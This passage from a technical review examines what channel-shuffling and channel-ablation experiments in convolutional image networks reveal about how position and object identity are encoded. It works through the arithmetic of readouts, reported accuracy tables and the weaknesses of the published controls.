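The argument applies to cross-entropy but not to accuracy, which is not a convex function of the scores. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives a counterexample in which averaging lowers a classifier's accuracy. To build one with channels, suppose every cat is (2, 0, 0, 0) and every dog is (1, 1, 0, 0). Both totals are 2, so a readout with equal weights does no better than chance. But a readout that uses only the first position after the shuffle, and outputs "dog" when that value is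 above zero, is right for half the dogs and three quarters of the cats, an accuracy of 62.5%. Its cross-entropy is no better than a coin toss's, however the scores are scaled, so training does not favor it. Accuracy slightly above what the total allows is therefore possible in principle.

The limit also applies only to the readout. Earlier layers trained together with it can learn to give each class its own range of totals. The earlier layers could learn to do this in the shuffled network of Islam and colleagues, which kept much more of its ability to recognise objects than to locate them.

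### Sparse and distributed features under a full shuffle

In this example, four channels, each either 0 or 1, distinguish cats from dogs. Each channel independently has the wrong value on one image in five. Without these errors, any channel that differed between the two animals would identify them by itself, so every encoding would count as sparse. The table gives the best possible accuracy when cats and dogs are equally common, and the number of channels needed to reach 90% of that accuracy.

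| Cat | Dog | Error-free totals | Accuracy before shuffle | Channels needed | Accuracy after shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 and 2 | 89.6% | 3 | 50% |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 and 3 | 80% | 1 | 75.2% |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 and 4 | 89.6% | 3 | 89.6% |

When the cat is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the dog (0, 0, 1, 1), one channel gives 80% accuracy. A second adds nothing, since it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. Three channels can take a majority vote and reach 89.6%, which makes this a small example of distributed encoding. The shuffle destroys it as completely as it destroys the one-channel feature in the first row, because in both cases the totals for cats and dogs follow the same distribution. When the dog is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the cat (1, 0, 0, 0), one channel is again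 enough, yet most of the accuracy survives the shuffle because dogs have higher totals.

A more flexible readout would not change these figures, because when every value is 0 or 1, the total contains all the information that survives a random ordering.

A full shuffle therefore doesn't distinguish sparse from distributed encoding. If a feature can't be detected after the shuffle, we can infer only that images with and without it had similar channel totals. Location is a plausible example, because moving an object from left to right may strengthen some channels and weaken others by about the same amount, whether the move affects two channels or two hundred.

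### Shuffling a tenth of the channels

Shuffling only some channels does separate the two. In a layer of 2,048 channels, such as the last one in ResNet-50, one can shuffle 205 randomly chosen channels among themselves and leave the other 1,843 in place. One can then run the test images through a readout trained on the intact layer, without retraining anything, and repeat the test with other random sets of 205.

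If the readout takes a feature from a single channel, that channel has a 205 in 2,048 chance, or about 10%, of being in the shuffled set. When it is, the readout almost always receives another channel's value instead, and the feature is lost for that run. A feature spread evenly over 100 channels loses an average of about 10 of them per run, with a standard deviation of about 3.

For the general case, let $c_i$ be the share of the feature's signal that comes through channel $i$, with the shares adding up to 1, and let $p = 205/2048$. The signal could be the average gap between the readout's scores for images with and without the feature. Ignoring for now the values that arrive from other channels, the share $L$ lost in a run has

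$$\mathbb{E}[L] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\sum_i \Big(c_i - \frac{1}{C}\Big)^2.$$

This follows from Han's formula for samples drawn without replacement. The average loss is 10% however many channels carry the feature, but the standard deviation falls from 30 percentage points for one channel to 9.5 for ten equal channels, 2.9 for a hundred and 0.7 for a thousand. The loss is all or nothing when one channel carries the feature, and roughly follows a bell curve when many channels each contribute a little.

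The average loss of accuracy can differ even though the average loss of signal is the same. Suppose the readout is perfectly accurate on a balanced yes/no question. If it relies on one channel, its accuracy is 100% in nine runs out of ten and around 50% in the tenth, averaging 95%. If it relies on a hundred channels, it loses about a tenth of its signal in every run and may still be 100% accurate. How many answers change depends on how far the scores were from the decision threshold, so it is better to measure the signal.

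For the test to work, all the images in a run must share the same set of 205 channels. If the set changes from image to image, the one-channel readout scores about 95% in every run, and the spread between runs that the test relies on disappears. The misplaced values also add noise, which averaging over several orders of the same set before comparing sets can reduce. The test also needs enough sets to make missing a given channel unlikely. With fifty sets, the chance that none of them includes it is about 0.5%.

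The spread gives an effective number of channels, which can differ from $k$, the smallest number that suffices. If half of a feature's signal comes through one channel and the rest is spread evenly over 99, the spread is about what four equal channels would produce. Redundancy has the opposite effect, making the effective number larger than $k$. A readout that averages the hundred noisy brightness channels of the earlier example will behave like a hundred-channel readout in this test, although any twenty would do nearly as well. The effective number is arguably more useful than $k$ for predicting the effect of editing a channel, since it describes what the trained readout depends on.

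### Hidden layers and spatial maps

If there is a hidden layer between the shuffle and the scores, averaging the weights no longer averages the scores, so the argument for equal weights fails. Lyle and colleagues raise the same caveat about non-linear models in general. Shuffling preserves all the values in the list, so a non-linear readout can still use the largest value, the number of active channels, or how unequal the values are.

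Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, show that order-blind functions have the form

$$f(z_1, \dots, z_C) = \rho\Big(\sum_j \phi(z_j)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ transforms each value before the addition and $\rho$ transforms the sum. (For real-valued entries their proof needs lists of a fixed length, which the channels of a layer are.) If $\phi$ squares its input, the cat (2, 0, 0, 0) gives 4 and the dog (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 2, so a pair with identical totals becomes separable. No choice of $\phi$ and $\rho$ can separate (1, 0, 0, 0) from (0, 1, 0, 0).

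In *Janossy Pooling*, Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018) measured how much a non-linear readout adds. They trained networks to report either the sum of five random integers between 0 and 99 or the range between the largest and the smallest. One network transformed each number separately and added up the results. With a linear final layer, it got the sum right essentially every time but the range only 4% of the time. With a hidden layer of 100 units, it got the range right 97% of the time. They also trained a recurrent network, which reads the numbers one after another, on a new random order each time. This is a closer parallel to a fresh shuffle, and the network found the range in 98% of cases from a single order. Integers are much simpler than channel values, but these results make it risky to assume that a readout with a hidden layer uses only the total.

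Placing the shuffle before a convolution changes more. Whole maps then trade places, and the values within each map stay together. Let $w_i(\delta)$ be a filter's weight for input channel $i$ at offset $\delta$. Averaged over all orders, the filter's output at position $q$, before any ReLU, is

$$\sum_\delta \bar w(\delta) \sum_i z_i(q + \delta),$$

which is one averaged slice of the filter applied to the sum of all the maps. That sum still shows where things are. Suppose only one channel responds to a wheel, and its map has two positions, reading (1, 0) for a wheel on the left and (0, 1) for one on the right. After pooling, both become ½ and the location is gone, with or without a shuffle. If the maps are kept, their sum is still (1, 0) or (0, 1) in any channel order.

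A ReLU usually follows the convolution, so the network can use more than this sum. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), the form with $\phi$ and $\rho$ can also approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of vectors that doesn't depend on their order. This applies to maps because each map is a vector of its values. For example, the maps (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only the first pair includes a map with both positions active. A non-linear network can detect this difference whatever order the maps are in.

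The convolution also produces each output channel with its own fixed filter. The output channels are noisier than before, but they have stable identities again, so later layers can distinguish them. A feature may therefore survive a shuffle before a convolution, where Fan and colleagues applied theirs, but disappear under a shuffle between pooling and the readout, where Islam and colleagues applied theirs.

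## What happened when researchers shuffled channels

The two papers that shuffled whole layers seem at first to disagree. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the channels of a network that classified 74% of images correctly, its accuracy fell to chance. In Islam and colleagues' experiment, a shuffled network still identified about 70% of objects correctly and mainly lost the ability to locate them.

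### Shuffling the last four convolutions of VGG-16

Fan and colleagues used VGG-16 and CIFAR-100. They shuffled the channels entering the last 30% of the network's 13 convolutional layers (the last four). For comparison, they also ran a spatial shuffle, which kept each map in its channel but randomly rearranged the values within it, using a separate order for each map.

| Shuffle in training | Shuffle in testing | Accuracy |
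|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.10% |
| None | Channels | 1.04% |
| Channels | Channels | 67.56% |
| Channels | None | 67.80% |
| None | Positions | 23.49% |
| Positions | Positions | 74.07% |
| Positions | None | 73.74% |

Under the channel shuffle, a normally trained network's accuracy was 1.04%, about the same as the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. This shows how completely the trained weights depend on channel identity. Ito and colleagues used the same dependence to lock a model with a secret key.

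A network trained with the shuffle from the start recovers most of the accuracy, reaching 67.56% on 100 classes. It scores almost the same when the channels are in their normal order at test time, since the shuffle could have produced that order during training. A linear readout after a full shuffle can use only the channel total. Accuracy can be higher than that would suggest because a convolution follows each shuffle in this network, so more than the total gets through.

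Accuracy falls steeply as the channels of more layers are shuffled. Shuffling only the last layer lowers it by about 2.7 points and shuffling the last four lowers it by 6.5, but with the last ten shuffled the network reaches just 4.84%. Each convolution restores channel identity and the next shuffle removes it, so information about the image has to pass ten times in a row through quantities that don't depend on channel order. The earlier layers may also be more sensitive. Fan and colleagues checked this for the spatial shuffle by shuffling one layer at a time, and found that shuffling a single early layer reduced accuracy about as much as shuffling that layer and all the later ones together. They did not report the same check for channels, and they ran the channel shuffle on only one network and one dataset.

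### Is channel identity more important than position?

Fan and colleagues conclude that spatial information plays a much smaller role than channel information. Their figures support this for VGG-16, but the comparison is uneven because the layers in the table have hundreds of channels to shuffle and at most 16 positions. In the usual VGG-16 design, pooling has shrunk a 32-pixel image to 4 × 4 positions by the tenth convolution and to 2 × 2 by the last three. The paper gives no map sizes for VGG-16, but the 37.70 million weights it reports for the model on images of this size fit the usual design. Performance drops more when the spatial shuffle also covers earlier layers, which have larger maps. It drops by 2.66 points when the last seven layers are shuffled and by 17 points when the last ten are.

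Besides removing position, the spatial shuffle removes information about which features occurred together. Each map gets its own random order, so values that used to sit at the same place in different channels no longer line up when they reach the next convolution. This may explain much of the drop in accuracy to 23.49% in the network that had not trained with the shuffle. Each channel keeps its average value, which is apparently enough to keep accuracy far above chance.

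Object detection, which requires drawing a box around each object, shows more clearly what the spatial shuffle removes. Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 detector on PASCAL photographs with the last layer of its backbone shuffled spatially. The detection score fell from 50 to 34. The share of predictions with the right class hardly changed (73.3% before, 73.7% after), but the share with the right class and a badly placed box doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%. Small objects were affected most. The boxes were less accurate but not random.

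More recently, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) used a different intervention in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*. They split each convolution into two steps. The first filters every channel separately and combines neighbouring positions, and the second combines the channels at each position. They then froze one step at its random starting weights and trained only the other, in ResNets and in ConvMixer, a newer convolutional network that already has this two-step design.

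Networks that learned only to combine channels came close to fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the ResNets grew wider. Networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. Because ImageNet images are much larger than CIFAR's, small feature maps are a less likely explanation for these results than for those from VGG-16.

Part of the difference still comes from the number of weights. In the ResNets, each input channel has nine spatial filters of 3 × 3 weights, so a layer with $c_{\text{in}}$ input and $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels has $81\,c_{\text{in}}$ spatial weights and $9\,c_{\text{in}}c_{\text{out}}$ channel-combining weights. With 64 channels in and out, a layer has 5,184 spatial weights and 36,864 channel-combining weights. With 512, it has 41,472 and about 2.4 million. Cazenavette and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and answer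 that ordinary convolutions have it too. That is true, but the imbalance means that the experiment compares training a small part of the network with training nearly all of it.

The network also needs spatial filtering. Accuracy dropped considerably when every channel received the same nine random filters, and collapsed when the filters passed each value through unchanged. The network can learn which filtered maps to combine, but only if the maps are varied and each channel keeps its identity. The random filters stayed fixed during training, so a given channel always carried the same random mixture of neighbouring pixels. Drawing new filters at every pass, the equivalent of a fresh shuffle, would be a different experiment.

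Cazenavette and colleagues also report that the networks with frozen spatial filters were harder to fool with adversarial images on CIFAR-10. The attacks were mild, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range in one or two steps, and the advantage disappeared once the networks were trained on such images. In ConvMixer, smoothing the random filters improved accuracy under the strongest attack by over 25% in relative terms without reducing accuracy on clean images. They infer that smoothness can't be what makes learned filters vulnerable, but they don't identify the cause.

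### Locating an image on a grid

Islam and colleagues asked where a network stores position after pooling has removed the spatial maps. They placed a CIFAR-10 image in one cell of an otherwise black grid of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 cells, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict which cell it was in. In a second task, the network classified the object instead.

The researchers built two versions, GAPNet and PermuteNet. GAPNet has no final linear layer. It follows the design of Lin and colleagues, with one map per class and each map's average as that class's score, so locating a picture on a 3 × 3 grid requires nine maps. PermuteNet keeps the usual linear layer and shuffles the pooled channels before they reach it.

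GAPNet located the picture with 100% accuracy on every grid. The table gives Islam and colleagues' other results as percentages for the 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids, in that order. Padding is the border that a convolution adds around each map so that the filter can be applied at the edge. It can be zeros, a mirror image of the map or copies of the outermost values.

| Padding | Location, PermuteNet | Object, GAPNet | Object, PermuteNet |
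|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 78.8 / 37.8 / 21.4 | 82.6 / 82.4 / 82.1 | 73.6 / 72.2 / 69.9 |
| Mirrored | 78.3 / 36.3 / 23.2 | 83.8 / 83.4 / 82.9 | 71.1 / 71.4 / 65.7 |
| Copied | 78.3 / 40.1 / 23.6 | 83.1 / 82.9 / 82.8 | 72.0 / 71.5 / 71.4 |

The paper does not state whether PermuteNet draws a new order at every pass, but the order almost certainly keeps changing during training, because neither alternative fits the reported accuracies. If one order had been fixed throughout, the linear layer would have learned it and location accuracy would have stayed near 100%. If training had used one order and testing another, object accuracy would have fallen to around 10%, as in the untrained case of Fan and colleagues.

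GAPNet can locate a picture even after averaging over all positions if its earlier layers make one channel respond only to pictures on the left. That channel's average is then high for those pictures and low for the rest. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it needs a landmark, such as the edge of the image, to tell left from right. Earlier studies that Islam and colleagues cite found that zero padding was a major source of this position information. GAPNet's perfect scores with the other two kinds of padding show that zeros are not necessary.

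*Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) traced how information about location spreads inward from the edges, using networks that predict positions in a sequence. Without normalisation layers, the information advanced a fixed distance with each layer and never reached the middle. Adding normalisation layers made it spread faster, and the last few layers could locate every position. Sensitivity to position also appears outside artificial tasks. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global average pooling made VGG-based classifiers much less sensitive to image shifts, but that a periodic pattern of sensitivity remained.

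Islam and colleagues tried to remove this sensitivity by training on two crops of each image and penalising differences between their pooled channel values. On CIFAR-100, the share of images that kept their predicted class after a shift of up to 8 pixels rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, with accuracy unchanged at 72.6%. On ImageNet it rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%. They compared the method with a plain network and with BlurPool, which blurs the maps at each pooling step. They did not compare it with training on the two crops without the penalty, so some of the gain could come from the extra crops.

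### The number of classes

Islam and colleagues conclude from the table that information about an object's position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while information about its identity largely does not. The most striking evidence is that location accuracy falls from 78.8% to 21.4% as the grid grows, while object accuracy barely changes. But a larger grid also means more locations to choose from, with the number of cells rising from 9 to 25 to 49, while the number of object classes stays at 10.

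This matters a great deal behind a full shuffle, because the best linear readout sees only the channel total and each class must occupy its own stretch of that one line. Suppose the average totals for $n$ cells are evenly spaced between two fixed extremes, and the totals for individual pictures scatter around them in a bell curve. Let $R$ be the distance between the extremes in standard deviations of that scatter. If the readout picks the nearest average, its accuracy is

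$$A(n) = \frac{2(n-1)\,\Phi(h) - (n-2)}{n}, \qquad h = \frac{R}{2(n-1)},$$

where $\Phi(h)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $h$. An accuracy of 78.8% for nine cells requires $R \approx 18.9$. The same $R$ then gives 33% for 25 cells and 17% for 49. PermuteNet scored 37.8% and 21.4%, slightly better than a model in which nothing changes except the number of classes.

Nobody has checked whether the totals behave this way, and keeping $R$ fixed across grids is a guess. Still, the calculation shows that the steep fall doesn't require a special explanation based on position. For ten classes the formula gives 73%, close to PermuteNet's score on objects, but the match is probably partly luck, since even the unshuffled network misses about 17% of the objects.

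The object results give a rough estimate of the effect of grid size alone, because the number of classes stays at ten. Going from a 3 × 3 to a 7 × 7 grid increases the loss from shuffling by 3.2 points with zero padding, 4.5 with mirrored padding and 0.3 with copied padding. For location, where the number of classes also grows, the loss increases by about 55 to 57 points.

The fairest comparison in the table is therefore on the 3 × 3 grid, where the network chooses among nine cells or ten objects. With zero padding, the shuffled network locates the picture slightly more often than it names the object (78.8% against 73.6%). But shuffling lowers location accuracy by 21 points and object accuracy by only 9. With the other paddings, location drops by 22 points and objects by 11 to 13. The network keeps 76% of its above-chance accuracy for location under every padding, and 83% to 88% for objects.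 This difference is real but far smaller than the 7 × 7 grid suggests.

Even this difference may not be due to the kind of feature. The location networks trained for 20 epochs, while the object networks trained for 100 at ten times the learning rate. Twenty epochs were plenty for GAPNet, which had an easy task, but PermuteNet had to learn to express location through the channel total and might have done better with more training. Accuracy without shuffling also differs between the two tasks, so some of the objects that seem unrecognisable after shuffling may be ones that the unshuffled network also gets wrong.

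A better test would keep the 7 × 7 grid but reduce the location task to identifying which third of the picture contains the object, or would give the object task 49 classes. If the difference comes from the number of classes, location accuracy should hold up in the first version about as well as object accuracy does now, and object accuracy should fall sharply in the second.

### Trained to cope, or not

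The 1.04% reported by Fan and colleagues does not conflict with the 73.6% reported by Islam and colleagues. Fan and colleagues shuffled the channels of a network that had already learned to rely on fixed channels, whereas Islam and colleagues trained the whole network under the shuffle, so its earlier layers could adapt. When Fan and colleagues also trained under the shuffle, their network kept 91% of its normal accuracy. PermuteNet kept 89% of GAPNet's accuracy on the 3 × 3 grid with zero padding. The closeness of these two percentages means little, because the shuffles sit in different places and the tasks differ.

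In their supplement, Islam and colleagues tested a third situation, between these two, in which they froze a trained network and trained only a new readout under the shuffle. They used two ResNet-18 networks, one trained to classify ImageNet pictures and the other to segment PASCAL photographs. A new readout could recover the location of the CIFAR-10 picture from either network without the shuffle, but failed with it.

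This experiment is more informative about how ordinary networks encode features, because the earlier layers cannot adapt to the shuffle. It is also a cleaner comparison than GAPNet against PermuteNet, which differ in their last layers as well as in the shuffle. The unshuffled readout in the supplement applies a linear layer at each position and then averages. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that this gives exactly the same scores as averaging first and then applying the linear layer, so the two conditions differ only in the shuffle.

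The table sets out which combinations the two papers tested.

| Condition | Naming objects | Locating them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, old weights | 74.10% falls to 1.04% (Fan and colleagues) | No result |
| Trained network frozen, new readout | No result | Readout fails (Islam and colleagues) |
| Whole network trained under the shuffle | 67.56% instead of 74.10% (Fan and colleagues); 73.6% instead of 82.6% (Islam and colleagues, 3 × 3) | 78.8% instead of 100% (Islam and colleagues, 3 × 3) |

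The gap in the middle row is a serious problem for the claim about semantic content. Nothing in ordinary training pushes buses and poodles towards different channel totals, so shuffling would probably disrupt object recognition there too, perhaps as badly as location. Both kinds of feature would then depend on channel identity in ordinary networks, and PermuteNet's results would show only that training can encode ten object classes in a quantity that survives shuffling.

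The expected score under a full channel shuffle could be computed in one pass, without any random shuffling, by averaging the classifier's readout weights over all the channels. The classifier would then see only the sum of all the channels. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) describes a related intervention on networks whose pooled output consists of four blocks of 192 channels, one for each orientation of the image. Turning the image by 90 degrees moves the values from one block to the next. To test whether the classifier uses the identity of the blocks, the method replaces the four sets of readout weights with their average, so the classifier sees only 192 sums, each over four channels.

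### Later work on shuffled channels

No replication of either channel-shuffling experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several papers use similar operations for other purposes. *ShuffleBlock* (2021) exchanges patches between channels during training to prevent overfitting. A 110-layer ResNet did well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a shuffled fraction of 0.4 to 0.6, and one variant stopped shuffling before the end of training so that the network could finish without it. These results fit the finding that networks can adapt to partly scrambled channels, but they do not compare different kinds of features. *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy* (2019) uses "channel shuffling" to mean permutation importance, in which one channel's maps are exchanged between images.

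A more closely related study, *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025), reordered the last-layer feature channels of 14 vision models, mostly transformers, in 100 random ways, applying each order to every image. It then treated the list of channel values as a signal and measured how its energy was spread over frequencies. The spread hardly changed, which supports the view that channel order is arbitrary, at least by that measure. Because each channel kept its identity from image to image, the experiment doesn't show what a new shuffle for each image would do to any feature in those models.

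The studies also did not combine shuffling channels with counting how many each feature needs. Agrawal and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi, and Nanda and colleagues did the counting, while Fan and colleagues and Islam and colleagues did the shuffling. PermuteNet could have scored 78.8% whether a readout needed three or three hundred of ResNet-18's 512 pooled channels to find the picture's location.

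## What happens when selected channels are switched off

Islam and colleagues also looked for the channels that encode position in ordinary trained networks. They used channel ablation, which sets chosen channels to zero and measures how much worse the network performs. Unlike training a new readout, ablation tests whether the network's existing weights depend on those channels.

In the four-channel example, switching off channel 1 changes the answer from "car" to "cat". Channel 3 is already zero for this image, so switching it off does nothing. Switching off channel 2 raises the car score from 6 to 7 and lowers the cat score from −1 to −2, which widens the correct answer's lead.

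Removing several hundred channels will harm almost any network, whatever those channels encode. An ablation experiment therefore needs a control, usually the same number of channels picked at random. If removing the selected channels does more damage than removing random ones, the network relies on them more than on most, though perhaps not for the reason the researchers expected.

### Channels that change when the image is mirrored

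The main experiment used DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained to label every pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. The layer under test has 2,048 channels. Islam and colleagues passed each validation image $x$ and its left-right mirror image $\tilde x$ through the network, pooled the channels, and gave channel $j$ the score

$$r_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big|z_j(x) - z_j(\tilde x)\big|,$$

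where $z_j$ is the channel's pooled value and $D$ is the set of images. A mirror image contains the same objects in different places, so a channel that ignores position should keep its value. A channel that goes from 5 to 2 adds 3 to its sum, and one that stays at 5 adds nothing. They then set the highest-scoring channels to zero, without retraining, and measured the mean IoU.

| Channels removed | Highest-scoring | Random |
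|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

The damage grows gradually as more channels are switched off. Switching off the top 100 channels lowers performance by 1.5 points more than switching off 100 random ones, and for the top 500 the difference is 5.8 points. The top fifth of the 500 channels accounts for about a quarter of the extra damage. If a few dozen dedicated channels held all the position information, removing the first 100 should have done most of the harm. Islam and colleagues also removed separate blocks of 100 channels, and lower-ranked blocks generally caused less damage. These results fit a graded, distributed code better than a few dedicated position channels. A few dedicated channels with many backups could also produce gradual damage, but position information would then still occupy many channels.

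*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different property. Removing 5 selected channels reduced the illusion-related signal by 5.4%, removing 19 by 9.3%, removing 84 by 36.2% and removing 186 by 56.6%. The confidence intervals are very wide (20% to 144% for 84 channels), so only the general trend deserves much weight.

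### Do these channels encode position?

Mirroring an image changes the direction objects face as well as their positions, so a channel that responds to left-facing cars will change its value wherever the car is. Islam and colleagues recognised that asymmetric filters could cause such changes and added two controls that use a copy of the network with flipped filters. The first compares the flipped network's responses to an image and its mirror image. The second compares the two networks' responses to the original image. Removing the channels that these controls ranked highest also did more damage than removing random ones.

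Neither control can separate position from orientation, assuming that the copy mirrors every filter from left to right. Mirroring both the filters and the image mirrors every map, and pooling gives the same values as before. If $z'$ is the flipped network, then $z'(\tilde x) = z(x)$ and $z'(x) = z(\tilde x)$. The first control measures $|z'(x) - z'(\tilde x)|$ and the second measures $|z(x) - z'(x)|$, so both equal the original score, $|z(x) - z(\tilde x)|$. Layers that skip every other pixel can introduce small differences, because the pixels they keep may not be symmetric. Apart from these differences, the three rankings must agree, even if no channel encodes position. A better control would move an object without mirroring it, as the grid of black cells did in the location task.

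The score also favours channels with large values. A channel that drops from 100 to 95 outranks one that drops from 2 to 0, although the second has lost its whole signal. Switching off strongly active channels probably also does more damage than switching off a random set, which includes channels that are rarely active. Random channels matched for average activation would be a fairer control.

Setting a channel to zero removes everything it carries, including information about what the objects are. Mean IoU falls if the network labels a pavement as a road, even if the remaining channels still encode exactly where the pavement is. To show that the removal destroyed position information in particular, one would have to train a location readout on those remaining channels.

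### Damaging one half of the image

A second ranking gives better evidence. Islam and colleagues selected images with pedestrians only in the left half and averaged the signed difference $z_j(x) - z_j(\tilde x)$ instead of its absolute value. If a channel rises by 3 on half the images and falls by 3 on the other half, its absolute score is 3 but its signed score is 0. A channel gets a high signed score only if it is consistently more active for the original images, with the pedestrians on the left. Images with pedestrians on the right give the corresponding ranking for that side.

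They presented this as a possible attack on a self-driving car. The Cityscapes images come from countries that drive on the right, so oncoming traffic appears in the left half of the image. Removing the top 10 "left" channels lowered the mean IoU of that half by 0.6 points, while removing the top 10 "right" channels lowered it by 0.08 points. The gap grew as they removed more channels. Removing channels from the unsigned ranking had an effect between the two. In the supplement, removing either set of channels hurt the matching half of the image more than the other half.

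Activation size does not easily explain that reversal, since switching off channels that are simply more important should hurt performance on both halves. The network therefore seems to rely on some channels more for one side than for the other. But the effects are small, and a loss of 0.6 points would not stop a car from detecting oncoming traffic. The two sides of a street scene also differ in more than their pedestrians, so the "left" channels may respond to oncoming cars or to the far pavement.

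### Pedestrian detectors

The supplement repeats the unsigned test on three pedestrian detectors, removing 100 channels from each. Islam and colleagues call the metric mean average precision, for which higher is better, but their table marks lower values as better. The metric is almost certainly the log-average miss rate. The detectors come from *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020), which uses that metric and the same names for its test settings. The supplement's scores for the intact Cascade R-CNN (7.55, 8.55, 27.47 and 26.89) are also close to the miss rates that *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) lists for a detector from the same collection (7.69, 9.16, 27.08 and 28.33).

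The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find. A detector can find more people by accepting more false alarms, so the benchmark averages the miss rate over false-alarm rates from one per hundred images to one per image. The table shows this average, in percent, for two settings. "Reasonable" covers pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, and "All" adds smaller and more hidden ones.

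| Detector | Setting | Intact | 100 random removed | 100 position removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Reasonable | 10.30 | 10.83 | 12.51 |
| Faster R-CNN | All | 30.34 | 31.92 | 34.36 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Reasonable | 7.55 | 7.85 | 8.44 |
| Cascade R-CNN | All | 26.89 | 27.17 | 28.57 |
| CSP | Reasonable | 11.05 | 11.05 | 11.14 |
| CSP | All | 37.57 | 38.05 | 38.82 |

Switching off the position channels does more damage than switching off random ones in every row, but for CSP in the "Reasonable" setting the difference is under a tenth of a point. For heavily hidden pedestrians, CSP's miss rate even fell slightly, from 41.35 to 41.24. Cascade R-CNN's layer has only 256 channels, so the experiment removed 39% of them, yet the miss rate in the "Reasonable" setting rose by less than one point. Either this layer is highly redundant or the detector makes little use of it.

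### Overall accuracy hides damage to single classes

A small average loss can hide a large loss on one class, as with the random subsets of Nanda and colleagues. This is why two studies from 2018 seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that memorise their training images depend more on individual units than networks that learn general patterns. They removed units in random order from a small fully connected network, an 11-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-50. Some networks had been forced to memorise by replacing a share of their training labels with random ones, and these lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five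 that did worst.

Morcos and colleagues then tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more, using the selectivity measure on which the monarch butterfly unit scored 0.92. In the fully connected network, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing a unit (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

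Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing channels affects accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. Removing a channel in AlexNet's conv-5 that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss on one class lowers the average by 0.14 points.

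In the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any single channel reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%. But removing any one of more than half of the conv-5 channels lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With so many classes, the worst-hit one will always lose some accuracy by chance, so they also removed random directions from the layer, one at a time. This damaged the worst-hit class less than removing real channels did. A channel's selectivity also predicted whether removing it would badly damage a class, but not how much overall accuracy would fall, so the two studies are compatible.

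Zhou and colleagues also removed channels one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. They probably chose the channels and measured the drop in accuracy on the same images, which would exaggerate the drop.

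In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. They ranked the channels on training images and tested on new ones. For each class, they measured how well the network separated it from all the others, where chance is 50%.

| Channels kept | "Ski resort" accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
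|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important channels, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. The top 20 channels are necessary for the class and nearly sufficient, since they alone keep 88% of its above-chance accuracy. The other classes behaved similarly. Removing each class's top 20 channels lowered accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

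By this measure, a scene class depends on about 4% of the layer, far less than the hundreds of channels in the position experiments. The comparison is loose, because Bau and colleagues ranked channels by how much damage removing them does, while Islam and colleagues ranked them by a property that may only partly reflect position. A ranking by damage will always find a smaller set. Channels can also be necessary for a class without being the only ones that hold information about it. To be classified correctly, a ski resort photograph must score higher for its own class than for 364 others, including other snowy scenes, so a modest drop in that score may be enough to cause an error.

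Training methods can change how much a class depends on single channels. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout on half of the conv-5 channels. Removing any one channel then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, though individual channels in the layer below became more important. But Nanda and colleagues found that dropout hardly changed the redundancy of a layer. The results may differ because Nanda and colleagues trained a new readout for each subset of channels, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept the old weights. Dropout could train a network to use redundant information that its channels would contain even without dropout.

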